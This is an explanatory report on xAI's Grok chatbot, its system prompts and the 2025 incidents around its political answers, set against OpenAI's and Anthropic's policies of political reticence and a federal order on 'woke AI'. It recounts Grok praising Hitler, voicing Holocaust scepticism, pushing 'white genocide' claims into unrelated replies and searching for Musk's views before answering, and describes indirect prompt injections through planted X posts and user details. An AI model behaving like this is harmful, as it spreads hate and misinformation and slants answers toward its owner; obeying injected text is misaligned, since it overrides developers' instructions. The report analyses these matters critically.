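# xAI's Grok and the rejection of political reticence

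## What Grok is and how a developer shapes its political answers

Grok is a chatbot and the family of large language models behind it, programs that learn to continue text, and so to answer questions, by training on enormous amounts of it. Elon Musk's company xAI launched it in November 2023. Musk, who also owns the social network X (formerly Twitter), wanted an alternative to chatbots he regards as left-leaning (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). Most AI developers ask their models to practise political reticence, which means giving facts and arguments on a contested question of values without volunteering an opinion. In July 2025, xAI told Grok not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims as long as they were well substantiated. Within days, the chatbot was praising Hitler on X. The next version of Grok, released the same week, sometimes searched for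 Musk's posts before answering a disputed question.

X had merged into xAI by the summer of 2025. In 2026 Musk folded xAI into his rocket company, SpaceX, which went public that June, and the AI business became SpaceXAI. On 4 October 2026 he announced that it would be renamed SpaceXSI. Chu (2026), in *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*, and KSL's *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI* reported that President Trump had called for the term "Super Intelligence". The instructions and incidents of 2025 all date from when the company was still called xAI.

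They also involved two different models. Grok 3, released in February 2025, produced the antisemitic posts, and Grok 4, released on 9 July, ran the searches for Musk's opinions. SpaceX released the most recent version, Grok 4.7, on 21 September 2026 (Deutscher, 2026, *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*). In a May 2026 filing, which the independent AI researcher Simon Willison quotes on his weblog, SpaceX told prospective investors that it was already training Grok 5.

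Musk promised that Grok 4 would be "maximally truth-seeking" and used the same words for Grok 4.5 a year later (Axios' *Scoop*, 2026), although by then the company was selling the model mainly as a tool for programming and office work. The phrase suits questions of fact better than questions of value, and most political questions involve both.

### The bot, the app and the developer interface

People use Grok in three main ways. On X, a user can reply to a post with a question ("is this real?" is typical) and tag @grok. The bot then publishes a reply, often under 450 characters, that anyone can read and share. In the Grok chat app, on the web and on phones, users can have longer conversations that only they see. The developer interface, or API, lets other companies send text to the model from their own software and pay by volume.

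Each route has its own system prompt. *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts*, a report from May 2025, defines this as the instructions a chatbot receives before the user's messages. xAI writes the system prompts for the bot and the app, while outside developers who use the API write them for their own products. On GitHub, a site where programmers share code, SpaceXAI publishes a collection of prompts for the chat assistant and the @grok bot, and a separate software kit for the API. As of September 2026, the company had last updated the prompts on 18 November 2025.

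A different prompt can make the same model behave very differently. Grok's website offers a range of personas, including a doctor, a therapist and a romantic companion. 404 Media's *Grok exposes underlying prompts for its AI personas* found that xAI had instructed one of them to be a "crazy conspiracist" and to persuade users that a secret global cabal runs the world. That persona's output is not good evidence of how Grok generally answers political questions, but a screenshot of it looks much like a screenshot of any other Grok answer.

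Sometimes the model differs as well. In June 2026, while SpaceX and Tesla employees were testing Grok 4.5, an older model a third of its size still ran Grok on X, according to IANS's *Grok 4.5 enters private testing at SpaceX, Tesla* (2026). A test of one route is therefore, by itself, little evidence about the others. For its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), the child-safety organisation Common Sense Media tested Grok's phone app, website and @grok account as separate access points. A researcher who sends political questions through the API measures the effects of training and of any instructions the researcher adds. Replies collected from X are also affected by xAI's prompt for the bot, the posts the bot found and the argument it was replying to.

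### One question, layer by layer

Suppose an X user tags @grok in a thread and asks whether the United States should admit white South Africans as refugees. The Trump administration began admitting them in 2025, while Trump and Musk were both promoting the unfounded claim of a "white genocide" in South Africa. Part of the question is factual (do attackers single out white farmers because of their race?), but facts can't settle the other part (whom should a country take in?).

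The reply depends on two kinds of thing: the model's weights, which are the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and the text in front of the model when it answers. In symbols, the model draws its answer *a* from a probability distribution

p_θ(*a* | *s*, *t*, *r*, *q*)

where θ stands for the weights, *s* for the system prompt, *t* for the thread, *r* for any search results and *q* for the question. Training changes θ. Everything to the right of the bar is text, and the model receives it as one long string.

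In bulk training, the first stage, the developer trains the model to predict the next word across a vast body of writing, and the weights gradually take on the patterns of that writing. In March 2024, xAI published Grok-1, a model at this stage, with 314 billion weights and no tuning for any particular task. Given the refugee question, a model like that might continue with a newspaper paragraph, a lobby group's press release or an angry post, since it has learned from all of these. Grok's training text includes posts from X. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism school, told Czopek that X can be rampant with misinformation and conspiracy theories. A claim that appears thousands of times in the text becomes easier for the model to produce, whether or not it is true.

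Post-training turns this into an assistant. The developer trains the model further on examples of good answers, then applies reinforcement learning, in which it scores the model's attempts and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The way a model handles political questions is largely formed at this stage. It may learn to lay out the case for and against admitting the refugees and stop there, to refuse, or to give a verdict. Jeremy Blackburn, a computing professor at Binghamton University, told Czopek that developers align every model to some set of ideals or preferences. It is hard to tell from outside which ideals xAI rewarded. The company launched Grok 4 without a system card, the technical report that usually accompanies a new model.

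On 21 June 2025 Musk asked X users for statements that were politically incorrect but factually true, to use in training Grok. The replies included claims that second-hand smoke is not real and that Covid-19 vaccines had caused millions of unexplained deaths. Statements like these could enter at either stage of training, and the harm they did would depend on who checked them first.

The remaining steps don't change the model's weights. The system prompt comes before the user's question and can govern tone, length, which sources to trust and whether to take sides. In its published prompt from July 2025, xAI also told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased. On the refugee question, that instruction would tend to make Grok discount much of the reporting on South African farm murders.

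The clearest case of a prompt shaping Grok's answers concerns South Africa. In May 2025 Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in replies about baseball, animals and taxes, and xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt that required a specific response on a political topic. When one user asked about a pitcher's pay, the reply left out baseball and called the genocide claim "highly debated", but it also reported that South African courts and officials had described the narrative as "imagined". The instruction seems to have forced the subject into the reply without controlling everything Grok wrote about it. The rest presumably came from training or search.

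The prompt can also include details about the user. In late 2024 Grok's system prompt began with the user's name, X handle and location, as the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed in work that Willison summarises. Rehberger used these details to plant instructions that took effect only for chosen users. If a model has any tendency towards accommodation (shifting its answers to fit the user's apparent views), such details could also influence its answers before the user has expressed a view.

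Search results add other people's writing to the prompt, some of it only minutes old. Willison noted in February 2025 that Grok 3 on X apparently searched for relevant posts as part of every response. Another user, Fabian Stelzer, took advantage of this by publishing posts that paired a nonsense word with hidden instructions. After that, anyone who used the word in a question to Grok got a haiku about an AI product called Glif. Programmers call this indirect prompt injection. It works because the model cannot reliably separate its developer's instructions from a stranger's text once both are in the same string. Political posts can affect an answer even without hidden instructions. A search on South African refugees in mid-May 2025 would have returned many posts from one side of the argument, including some by the site's owner.

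The last influence on Grok's answer is the thread it replies in. The same question can appear under a link to a court ruling or under twenty posts insisting that a genocide is in progress, and the bot's reply continues that conversation. xAI later blamed part of the July 2025 episode on instructions to match the tone and context of a post, which it said had led the bot to reinforce leanings already present in a thread, including hate speech. In the chat app, the user's earlier messages play the same role.

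A developer can also put a filter between the model and the public. On the evening of 8 July 2025, the @grok account posted that xAI had acted to "ban hate speech before Grok posts on X". Such a filter stops certain replies from appearing but doesn't make the model less likely to write them.

### What xAI can change in minutes, and what needs retraining

The system prompt is the quickest thing to change, since it is only text that xAI's servers place in front of each message. In February 2025 users found that someone had told Grok to ignore sources saying that Musk or Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI engineer, wrote that an employee had made the change thinking it would help, and that the company reversed it as soon as users pointed it out. A prompt that is quick to change is also easy to change without proper approval, and by xAI's own account somebody altered Grok's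 political behaviour that way twice in four months. After the second change, in May, xAI promised that employees would no longer be able to modify the prompt without review.

Search results and threads change constantly without xAI doing anything, but the company can limit when the model searches and what it does with the results, either through software or with another line in the prompt.

Changing the weights takes far longer. Grok 4.5 gives a rough idea of how long the later stages take. Musk first disclosed its underlying model, V9, in late May 2026. The company then trained it further on data from the coding assistant Cursor and continued with reinforcement learning. Employees had the result by 28 June and the public had it on 8 July, about six weeks after the disclosure. Bulk training takes additional time, though Musk said in June that he intended to release models trained from scratch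 every month for the rest of 2026, IANS reported. At that pace, even the weights, the slowest layer to change, would be replaced quickly by the standards of 2025.

People disagree about how much a single line of a prompt can change a model's answers. Mahadevan told Czopek that one sentence can fundamentally change how such a system responds. The programmer Ian Bicking, whom Willison quotes, objected that a prompt tweak does not push other companies' models into Nazism, so xAI's looser approach to safety must share the blame. These views can be reconciled, because a prompt makes some answers more likely, but training determines which answers a prompt can easily produce. If the offending posts stop when engineers delete a line, then the line was necessary to produce them, but that does not show that it would have had the same effect on a model with different training.

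Some behaviour has no obvious source in the system prompt. Tim Kellogg, an AI architect at the software company Icertis, said that strange behaviour in the past had come from changes to system prompts, whereas Grok 4's searches for Musk's views seemed "baked into the core". The Associated Press reported his remark in *Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views before answering questions*, published by The Journal. xAI nevertheless addressed the searches by adding a line to the prompt that told Grok to rely on its own analysis. Such an edit can suppress a trained habit, but it leaves the habit in the weights and does not affect products that run under another prompt.

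### Chronology, February to July 2025

Czopek and Willison between them give the order of events.

- **17 February:** xAI releases Grok 3.
- **23 February:** xAI confirms and reverses an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Trump spread misinformation.
- **14 May:** News outlets report that the @grok bot is raising "white genocide" in replies to unrelated questions.
- **15 May:** xAI blames an unauthorised change to the prompt and promises to publish its system prompts.
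- **Mid-May:** Grok posts that it is "skeptical" of the figure of six million Jews murdered in the Holocaust.
- **21 June:** Musk asks X users for "politically incorrect" facts with which to train Grok.
- **4 July:** Musk announces that xAI has improved Grok "significantly".
- **4–6 July:** xAI adds the "politically incorrect" line to the published prompt over the holiday weekend.
- **8 July:** The @grok bot posts antisemitic comments and praises Hitler; xAI takes it offline for a time.
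- **9 July:** Musk says that Grok was "too compliant to user prompts"; xAI releases Grok 4 that night.
- **10–11 July:** Willison and the Associated Press report that Grok 4 sometimes searches for Musk's views before answering.
- **12 July:** xAI publishes its explanation of the 8 July posts, blaming three lines in the bot's prompt.
- **15 July:** xAI announces changes to Grok 4's prompts to stop the searches for Musk's opinions.

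## What political reticence asks of a model, and which part xAI rejected

Political reticence means not volunteering a verdict, and it applies only to questions of value that people seriously dispute. A reticent model has no reason to be vague about a crime rate or a historical event, because those are matters of fact. It can also say that slavery was wrong, because people don't seriously dispute that. The model still has to be useful, so someone who asks about abortion should learn something about the law, the medicine and the moral arguments.

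A reticent model can write advocacy on request. If a student asks for the best case for banning abortion, the student has chosen the side, and the model can write the essay without taking a side itself.

### Five policies and four questions

Critics of chatbots often equate reticence with evasion, which means declining or hedging where an informative and well-supported answer exists. A fluent answer can also be evasive. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, gives the example of a user who asks for the story of Tiananmen Square. It marks two replies as violations, a flat refusal and a pleasant paragraph about the square's monuments and cultural importance that leaves out the 1989 massacre.

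Candour means stating what the evidence supports, even when it is unpopular or offends one side, while opinion-voicing means taking a side on a question of values in the model's own name. A model can do either without the other. For example, it can bluntly reject a party's favourite statistic as false without telling anyone how to vote.

Even-handedness is harder to see because it only shows up when someone compares answers. A tester might ask for one essay defending abortion rights and another opposing them, then check whether the model argued both with the same care. In November 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released a method for checking how evenly a chatbot responds on political issues, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic steers Claude to acknowledge conservative positions*. A model that never states an opinion can still fail such a comparison if it writes one essay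 warmly and the other grudgingly, while a model with declared opinions could pass if it argues its opponents' case well.

The table shows how a model following each policy might answer four questions.

| | Is abortion wrong? | Does immigration raise crime? | Did the Holocaust happen? | Which party should I vote for? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Reticence** | Sets out the arguments, the law and the medical facts, with no verdict | Reports the evidence, without saying how many migrants to admit | Yes | Compares the parties on the issues the user cares about |
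| **Evasion** | "That's a very personal matter" | "Studies differ", and nothing more | "This is a sensitive subject" | Refuses to discuss elections |
| **Even-handedness** | Argues both cases equally well | Holds both sides' claims to one standard of evidence | Yes | Treats supporters of every party alike |
| **Candour** | Corrects either side's factual errors; evidence can't settle the rest | Reports the evidence, including what embarrasses each side | Yes | Points out false claims by any party |
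| **Opinion-voicing** | "Yes" or "No" | Adds that the country should admit more people, or fewer | Yes | Names a party |

Under any policy except evasion, a model would say that the Holocaust happened. The documentary and physical evidence is overwhelming, so a reply that gave deniers half the space would be wrong as well as offensive. Even-handedness requires judging both sides by the same standards, and here that produces a one-sided answer.

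A politically reticent model can also be candid about immigration and crime. In the United States, most studies find that immigrants commit crimes at lower rates than people born there. Official figures in Denmark and Sweden show some immigrant groups over-represented among offenders or suspects, and researchers disagree about how much of this age, sex and poverty explain. A reticent model should report all of this. It should decline only to say which border policy should follow, because that depends on how much weight someone gives to safety, economic growth or the claims of refugees.

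The policies differ on abortion and voting, where only the opinion-voicing model gives a verdict. Reticence looks most like evasion when the question is about voting, because neither a reticent nor an evasive model says which party to vote for, and a tester who recorded only that would score them the same. But if a user says that lower income tax matters most, a reticent model, unlike an evasive one, can say which party proposes the larger cut. The recommendation then follows from the user's priority rather than one supplied by the model.

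### The rules at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI published the current version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human intentions and values so that they can use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. OpenAI reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

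OpenAI retired most of its detailed guidance on style but kept some stronger defaults, including the one about approaching questions objectively, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not infer that they want one from what it thinks they would like to hear. This rule matters more now that OpenAI also wants its models to draw on past conversations and memories. A model that remembers a user's complaints about immigrants could easily slant its next answer about crime to match them.

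*OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the rule as allowing the model to take a side when asked. That could mean arguing for a position on request or saying what it believes. Under OpenAI's 2025 version, the model was to write an argument for almost any point on a spectrum of opinion. But when a user asked whether it believed in affirmative action, OpenAI approved the reply "I don't have any opinions on that", followed by an offer to present several perspectives. If a user insisted that it pick a side in a debate, the model could give the result of an imaginary coin toss.

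The October 2026 text has replaced that wording, but the older examples are still a reasonable guide to what OpenAI wants. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed the changes and judged the new version similar to the old in philosophy and practice.

For factual questions in the 2025 version, OpenAI told the model to emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support. For moral questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, the model was to describe laws, norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance. The exception was fundamental violations of human rights. If asked whether genocide is justified or slavery should be legal, the model was to state clearly that these are wrong. OpenAI also told it not to avoid a subject just because it is controversial, reasoning that refusing to discuss it is itself a form of agenda. If a user demanded a yes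 or no on whether it would be acceptable to misgender one person to stop a nuclear war, the model was to answer only "Yes".

Anthropic pursues much the same end by describing the values and character it wants its model to have, in *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026). Mowshowitz contrasts this emphasis on virtue with OpenAI's rules of action. On political and social topics, Anthropic wants Claude to be "rightly seen as fair and trustworthy by people across the political spectrum" (quoted in Finke and Casper, *Corporate Loyalty*, 2026). Claude should generally keep unsolicited political opinions to itself, as most professionals who deal with the public do. It should prefer neutral terms to loaded ones, give the best case for most viewpoints when asked, and stay accurate on sensitive subjects. Anthropic also considers it dishonest to give deliberately vague answers to avoid controversy, so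 it asks Claude to be candid as well as reticent.

The constitution does not contain every instruction Claude receives. Anthropic says in *Claude's new constitution* that it may issue supplementary guidelines on specific issues, which should never conflict with the constitution as a whole.

Both companies make reticence the default but let business customers change it, so the same model may be reticent in one product and partisan in another. In one of OpenAI's 2025 examples, a developer tells the model to answer as someone who opposes affirmative action. A user then asks whether it believes in affirmative action, and the approved reply begins with "No". OpenAI acknowledged that the user might not know about the developer's instruction. It set a stricter rule for ChatGPT, its own consumer product. Outside customisation there must not introduce biases that undermine users' ability to form informed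 opinions.

These documents describe what the companies are aiming for. OpenAI admits that its models do not yet fully reflect the new Spec.

### Why developers ask for reticence

One reason for reticence is scale. A newspaper columnist has a limited readership, and other columnists disagree. Finke and Casper point out that a popular chatbot's biases are copied identically across hundreds of millions of instances. They also cite studies in which models were more persuasive than humans, and one in which models' views influenced those of users. Anthropic is similarly concerned that if Claude nudged people towards its own views, the effect on society could be far larger than if one person did so. This argument is strongest when a few models dominate. If several popular models leaned in different directions, their biases might partly cancel out across society, though this would do little for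 someone who used only one of them.

Another reason for reticence is users' autonomy. In 2025 OpenAI called forming opinions "a core part of human autonomy and personal identity" and said the model should support a user's exploration without trying to influence the conclusion. In a related passage of the current Spec, which Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI worries that a model that privately decides what someone really wants, or what future society should choose, would substitute its own judgment for people's. But a user who asks for an opinion is making a choice too, and an adult can hear a chatbot's view of abortion without giving up their own. Autonomy is therefore a better argument against volunteering an opinion than against giving one when asked.

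The companies also want people in every party to trust their products. OpenAI argued in an October 2025 paper on political bias that people use ChatGPT to learn and explore ideas, and that this works only if they trust it to be objective. *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views*, an article about the paper, objected that OpenAI never defined "bias". But the company did measure specific behaviors. It looked for answers in which ChatGPT expressed its own political opinions, amplified a user's emotional language, covered only one side, or refused without justification. These correspond roughly to what this report calls opinion-voicing, accommodation, a lack of even-handedness, and evasion.

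Trust has commercial value, and lately political value too. Roytburg (2025), in *Anthropic says its latest model scores a 94% political ‘even-handedness’ rating*, noted that Anthropic was promoting its neutrality while the Trump administration stepped up its campaign against "woke" AI. The Decoder noted that the answers Anthropic rewards can include lines about respecting traditional values and institutions, and concluded that the company was adapting Claude to current political demands in the United States. A company that wants customers on both sides, and contracts from whichever party is in power, has good reason to appear neutral whether or not its models are neutral.

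### What Musk meant by "woke"

Musk was complaining about other companies' models before xAI existed. In December 2022, a few weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, he wrote on Twitter that the danger of training AI to be woke, "in other words, lie", was deadly. "Woke" once meant alert to racial injustice, and critics now use it for progressive views about race and gender in general. Calling a chatbot woke combines three complaints, that it hedges on facts, defers to mainstream sources and has a hidden political lean. A model can have any of these faults without the others, and each has a different remedy.

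xAI objected to hedging when it announced Grok in November 2023, promising that Grok would answer "spicy questions" that most other AI systems reject. The complaint is justified when a model withholds a good answer, and the remedy is candour. In February 2025, five months before xAI published its "politically incorrect" line, OpenAI set out a similar position in *Sharing the latest Model Spec*. It embraced "intellectual freedom", the idea that AI should let people explore and debate without arbitrary restrictions.

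The dispute over deference is about which sources count as good evidence. In June 2025 Grok told an X user that right-wing political violence in the United States had been more frequent and deadlier than left-wing violence since 2016. Musk replied that this was "objectively false" and that Grok was "parroting legacy media" (established newspapers and broadcasters). On this point xAI did differ from OpenAI, whose 2025 rules required the model to use reliable sources and to give each view attention in proportion to both its acceptance and the evidence for it. A model that follows those rules will usually side with established institutions and will repeat any mistake they share.

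Musk had picked a poor example, though, because researchers who count attacks and deaths had reached much the same conclusion as the newspapers. Distrust of the press can be a reason to check a claim, but it is not evidence that the claim is false, and anyone who rejects the newspapers' account still needs a better count.

Even a model that never gives a political verdict can have a hidden lean, steering the user through tone, emphasis and what it leaves out. In an example from OpenAI's 2025 rules, a user asks whether it is OK to celebrate Independence Day. One of the replies OpenAI rejects doesn't answer no but describes the holiday as one that "can be seen" as a chance to reflect on American ideals, then turns to the nation's failings and suggests amplifying under-represented voices. OpenAI objects that such a reply implies there is a correct way to celebrate.

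Google's Gemini is the best-known example supporting Musk's argument. In February 2024 it depicted America's founders and Nazi-era German soldiers as people of various races, and Google suspended its ability to generate images of people. Users also got Gemini to say that it would be wrong to misgender Caitlyn Jenner, a transgender celebrity, even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse.

Reticence can make a model's political bias harder to detect, because readers have no stated opinion to allow for. Finding the bias requires comparing many answers. Finke and Casper did this for a different kind of bias and found that models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI treated their own makers' controversies more leniently than other companies'. If the comparison reveals a political bias, the developer needs to make the model more even-handed. Encouraging it to be blunt would not help, because a model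 can be blunt about only one side's errors.

### Truth-seeking and neutrality in federal purchasing

On 23 July 2025, two weeks after Grok's antisemitic posts, President Trump signed an executive order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It applies to the large language models that federal agencies buy and does not regulate the private market. Its examples of the problem include the historical images and the answer about misgendering and nuclear war, which it attributes to unnamed AI models.

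Under the order, agencies may buy only models that comply with two "Unbiased AI Principles":

- **Truth-seeking:** models must be truthful when users ask for facts or analysis. They must prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
- **Ideological neutrality:** models must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not manipulate responses in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments in a model's outputs unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

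For most questions the two principles are compatible, and together they resemble OpenAI's policy. A compliant model would report the evidence on immigration and crime, say that the Holocaust happened, and not volunteer a view on abortion or which party to support. It could still argue for a position on request, because there is an exception for judgments that the user prompts. OpenAI's example of the undisclosed opponent of affirmative action would be much harder to justify in a product for a federal agency.

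The principles can conflict when an empirical claim has a political label. The order describes DEI as including the use of concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. Researchers can test whether employers treat equally qualified applicants differently by race, and experiments with matched job applications in the United States have repeatedly found that many do. A truth-seeking model should report those results, but an official who reads the neutrality principle broadly might see that answer as dogma. The order names no comparable concepts from the political right, so its definition of neutrality is not even-handed.

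The guidance that followed relies mostly on disclosure. The order instructed the Office of Management and Budget, the White House agency that oversees federal purchasing policy, to let vendors meet the requirement to be transparent about ideological judgments by disclosing system prompts, specifications or evaluations. It also told the office to avoid demanding model weights where practical. The office's memorandum of 11 December 2025 directed agencies to write both principles into contracts for language models and gave them until 11 March 2026 to update their procedures.

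At a minimum, agencies must obtain the vendor's acceptable-use policy, a model card, system card or data card, instructions for users, and a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles. Where they need more, they can ask about training, system prompts, content filters and the results of bias tests. The memorandum does not set a score that a model must reach to count as neutral.

### What xAI's stated policy left in place

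xAI described its own aims in nearly the same words as the order. Finke and Casper note that its communications present Grok as an attempt at a "maximally truth-seeking" and "politically neutral" system. The prompt that xAI published for the @grok bot in May 2025 told it not to defer blindly to mainstream authority or media, and to hold to truth-seeking and neutrality.

Taken literally, the July line covers only questions that evidence can answer, because it requires politically incorrect claims to be well substantiated. Nobody can substantiate "abortion is wrong" the way they can substantiate a crime rate, so the line doesn't permit Grok to take a side on abortion or recommend a party. On immigration and crime, it calls for candour, which a reticent model should show anyway. On the Holocaust, it permits only the one answer that the evidence supports.

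On paper, xAI kept the central part of political reticence, which is withholding a verdict on questions of value. It rejected two kinds of caution that often accompany this, reluctance to offend and trusting established media by default. OpenAI had already told its models not to avoid controversial subjects, so xAI differed from it mainly in rejecting default trust in established media.

xAI also chose an odd way to ask for candour. OpenAI's rules made bluntness depend on how clear the answer was. xAI singled out a class of claims by the offence they cause, which says nothing about whether they are true, and relied on the words "well substantiated" to keep out the false ones. "Neutrality" had to do similar work on questions of value, where xAI's published prompt had no counterpart to OpenAI's worked examples of when to withhold a verdict and when, as with genocide, to give one.

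## The published instructions: wording, revisions and gaps

xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts in May 2025, after the second unapproved edit to them that year. Until then xAI had neither published the prompts nor hidden them. Users could usually get Grok to recite its instructions, which is how the February edit came to light.

### Two edits without approval

The February line instructed Grok to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Fortune (2025) reported that Babuschkin blamed a former OpenAI employee who hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet" and had made the change without asking anyone. Babuschkin said Musk had no part in it.

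According to *xAI updated Grok to be more 'politically incorrect'*, a news report from that July, xAI had already patched Grok two days earlier to stop it saying that Musk and Trump deserved the death penalty. Unlike that patch, which only stopped Grok from recommending executions, the misinformation line restricted the facts Grok could use by telling it to ignore sources because of their conclusions. Under that rule, Grok would have to ignore any source that offered evidence against the two men.

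Babuschkin's defence, in a since-deleted post quoted by Willison, was that xAI leaves its prompts unprotected because "users should be able to see what it is we're asking Grok to do".

Removing the line did not permanently restore the old answer. The Decoder (2025) found that by 13 April, Grok 2 and Grok 3 had both stopped naming Musk and Trump as the biggest spreaders of misinformation on X, and instead called the question difficult and the evidence inconclusive. That may well be the better answer, since "biggest spreader" is hard to measure. But a user who saw only the answer couldn't tell whether the change came from a new prompt, more training or different search results.

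The May edit was cruder. xAI said someone made it at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* recounts that for several hours Grok brought up "white genocide" even in replies about HBO Max's new name and cuts to Medicaid. Someone then deleted many of the replies. xAI took more than a day to respond to reporters, and it did not identify who made the edit or quote its wording.

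xAI has never released the wording of the edit that led it to publish its prompts. Grok gave the social scientist Zeynep Tufekci a purported copy, but Platformer warned that chatbots invent such text. In *Don't Change My View*, Kröger and Barkett (2025) looked for real examples of biased prompts to test a method of detecting political steering, but had to leave this one out because xAI had kept it private.

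### The promise to publish

xAI said it would post the prompts on GitHub from then on, so that the public could comment on every alteration, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. It also promised a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock. Its promise to stop unreviewed changes was less new than it sounded, since the company admitted that it already had a review process and that whoever made the May edit had got around it.

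Publishing Grok's system prompts was a real concession by xAI. *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts* noted that when reporters compared the large AI companies that month, xAI and Anthropic were two of the only ones they found that had made their system prompts public. The file on GitHub gives outsiders the exact wording, whereas a prompt that users extract from a chatbot probably resembles the one it is running but may contain garbled or invented parts. Readers still have to trust xAI that the model receives the published text.

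### The revisions, May to September 2025

In the first instructions it published, xAI told the @grok bot that it was "extremely skeptical" and should not "blindly defer to mainstream authority or media". xAI also told it to treat its search results as a first pass rather than as its own beliefs, and to admit when it was unsure. Most of this is sensible advice for a bot that settles arguments in public.

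The text did not say that scepticism should depend on the strength of the evidence. That same month Grok wrote that it was "skeptical" of the Holocaust death toll "without primary evidence", although historians have such evidence. According to The Decoder (2025), xAI did not clarify at the time whether the unauthorised edit was connected to that reply. The published prompt and the reply both use the word "skeptical", which suggests a link but doesn't establish a cause.

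xAI added the "politically incorrect" line at 7:01 p.m. Eastern time on Sunday 6 July, two days after Musk announced an improved Grok. Its reply "should not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", xAI told the model, on one condition: "as long as they are well substantiated". For questions about current events, statistics or subjective claims, Grok was to look for "diverse sources representing all parties" and to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased".

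*Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) instead dates the change to the Monday, citing Lucas Hansen, a co-founder of the non-profit CivAI. Both dates could be right, because GitHub records when xAI posted a text, not necessarily when Grok began using it. Hansen considered the new wording more aggressive. After asking Grok in May not to accept a newspaper's claims on trust, xAI was now asking it to assume that the newspaper's opinions were biased.

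On the evening of 8 July, after the antisemitic posts, xAI deleted the "politically incorrect" line from Grok 3's prompt. The following night it released Grok 4, whose prompt contained the same line. Willison's GitHub account (simonw, 2025) has a copy of that prompt saved on 11 July, though one reader pointed out that it lacked the usual description of the model's tools. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) also reports the mismatch. xAI may have fixed the file that was in the news and forgotten the other one, or it may have decided that the line was safe with a newer model.

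xAI then restored the permission in a stricter form. After the company apologised for the 8 July posts, its revised instructions required politically incorrect claims to be "well substantiated with empirical evidence, rather than anecdotal claims", as The Decoder reported. They told Grok to presume bias in X users' opinions as well as the media's, and not to engage directly with people who seemed to be provoking or manipulating it.

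xAI also used the stricter wording in Grok 4's prompt, but it doesn't seem to have lasted there. Kröger and Barkett reproduce a version of the prompt, taken from xAI's repository by September 2025, that doesn't mention empirical evidence or X users. This version is probably later than the one with the stricter wording, because its instruction about Grok's identity includes the words "even when asked", which xAI added after first publishing the instruction in mid-July, according to Willison (2025). Unless the two versions belonged to different products, xAI tightened the test and then loosened it again within about two months.

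| Published text (2025) | Politically incorrect claims | Treatment of sources |
|---|---|---|
| May, @grok bot | No instruction | Do not defer blindly to mainstream authority or media |
| 6 July, Grok 3 | Allowed if "well substantiated" | Presume that opinions from the media are biased |
| 11 July, Grok 4 | Allowed if "well substantiated" | Presume that opinions from the media are biased |
| Mid-July, after the apology | Allowed if there is empirical evidence, not just anecdote | Presume that opinions from the media and X users are biased |
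| By September, Grok 4 | Allowed if "well substantiated" | Presume that opinions from the media are biased |

By September the prompt also included an instruction to reject any "inappropriate or vulgar" earlier output by Grok that appeared in a search, presumably because the July posts and the jokes about them were still circulating. Other companies patch their prompts this way too. Platformer cites a review of Claude's prompt, then 17,000 words long, that found many such quick fixes, including a reminder that Trump was president.

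### Who decides what is "well substantiated"

Under the "politically incorrect" line, Grok shouldn't hold back politically incorrect claims that are well substantiated. This permission doesn't extend to poorly substantiated claims, but xAI wrote no separate instruction telling Grok to withhold them.

Grok generates each claim and also assesses whether the evidence for it is good enough to meet the condition. Nobody at xAI reads a reply before it appears on X. xAI's instruction doesn't set a standard of evidence like the one in OpenAI's 2025 rules.

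Two replies from the weekend of 6 July illustrate the difficulty. Grok told one user that Jewish executives had founded and still dominated the major film studios, and that critics "substantiate" the claim that this fills films with progressive ideology. Jewish immigrants did found several of the studios, but the idea that Jews slip propaganda into films is an old antisemitic insinuation, and the unnamed critics in the reply were only asserting it. In another reply, Grok blamed flood deaths in Texas on cuts to the weather service by Trump and Musk. It gave exact percentages for the losses of funding and staff and for the error in the rainfall forecast, and ended a later post with "Facts over feelings". Such figures make a claim look substantiated, whether or not anyone has shown that the cuts delayed a warning.

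Both replies appeared before xAI published the new line, so they can't show its effect. Either xAI was late to update the public file or Grok already argued this way without the line. The replies do show how little support a language model can accept as enough to call a claim "substantiated". Requiring empirical evidence would have helped with the Texas reply if Grok had then looked for a study of the warnings. It would have helped less with the Hollywood reply, where the well-supported facts about who founded the studios make the unsupported part of the claim seem more credible.

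The presumption of media bias further weakens the condition. Read literally, it applies only to "subjective viewpoints", so Grok could still accept a newspaper's count of murders while discounting its columnists. But most disputed claims mix fact and opinion. For example, a report that quotes a criminologist saying there is no "white genocide" in South Africa contains a judgment based on police records. If Grok treats that judgment as mere opinion, it also discounts the records behind it.

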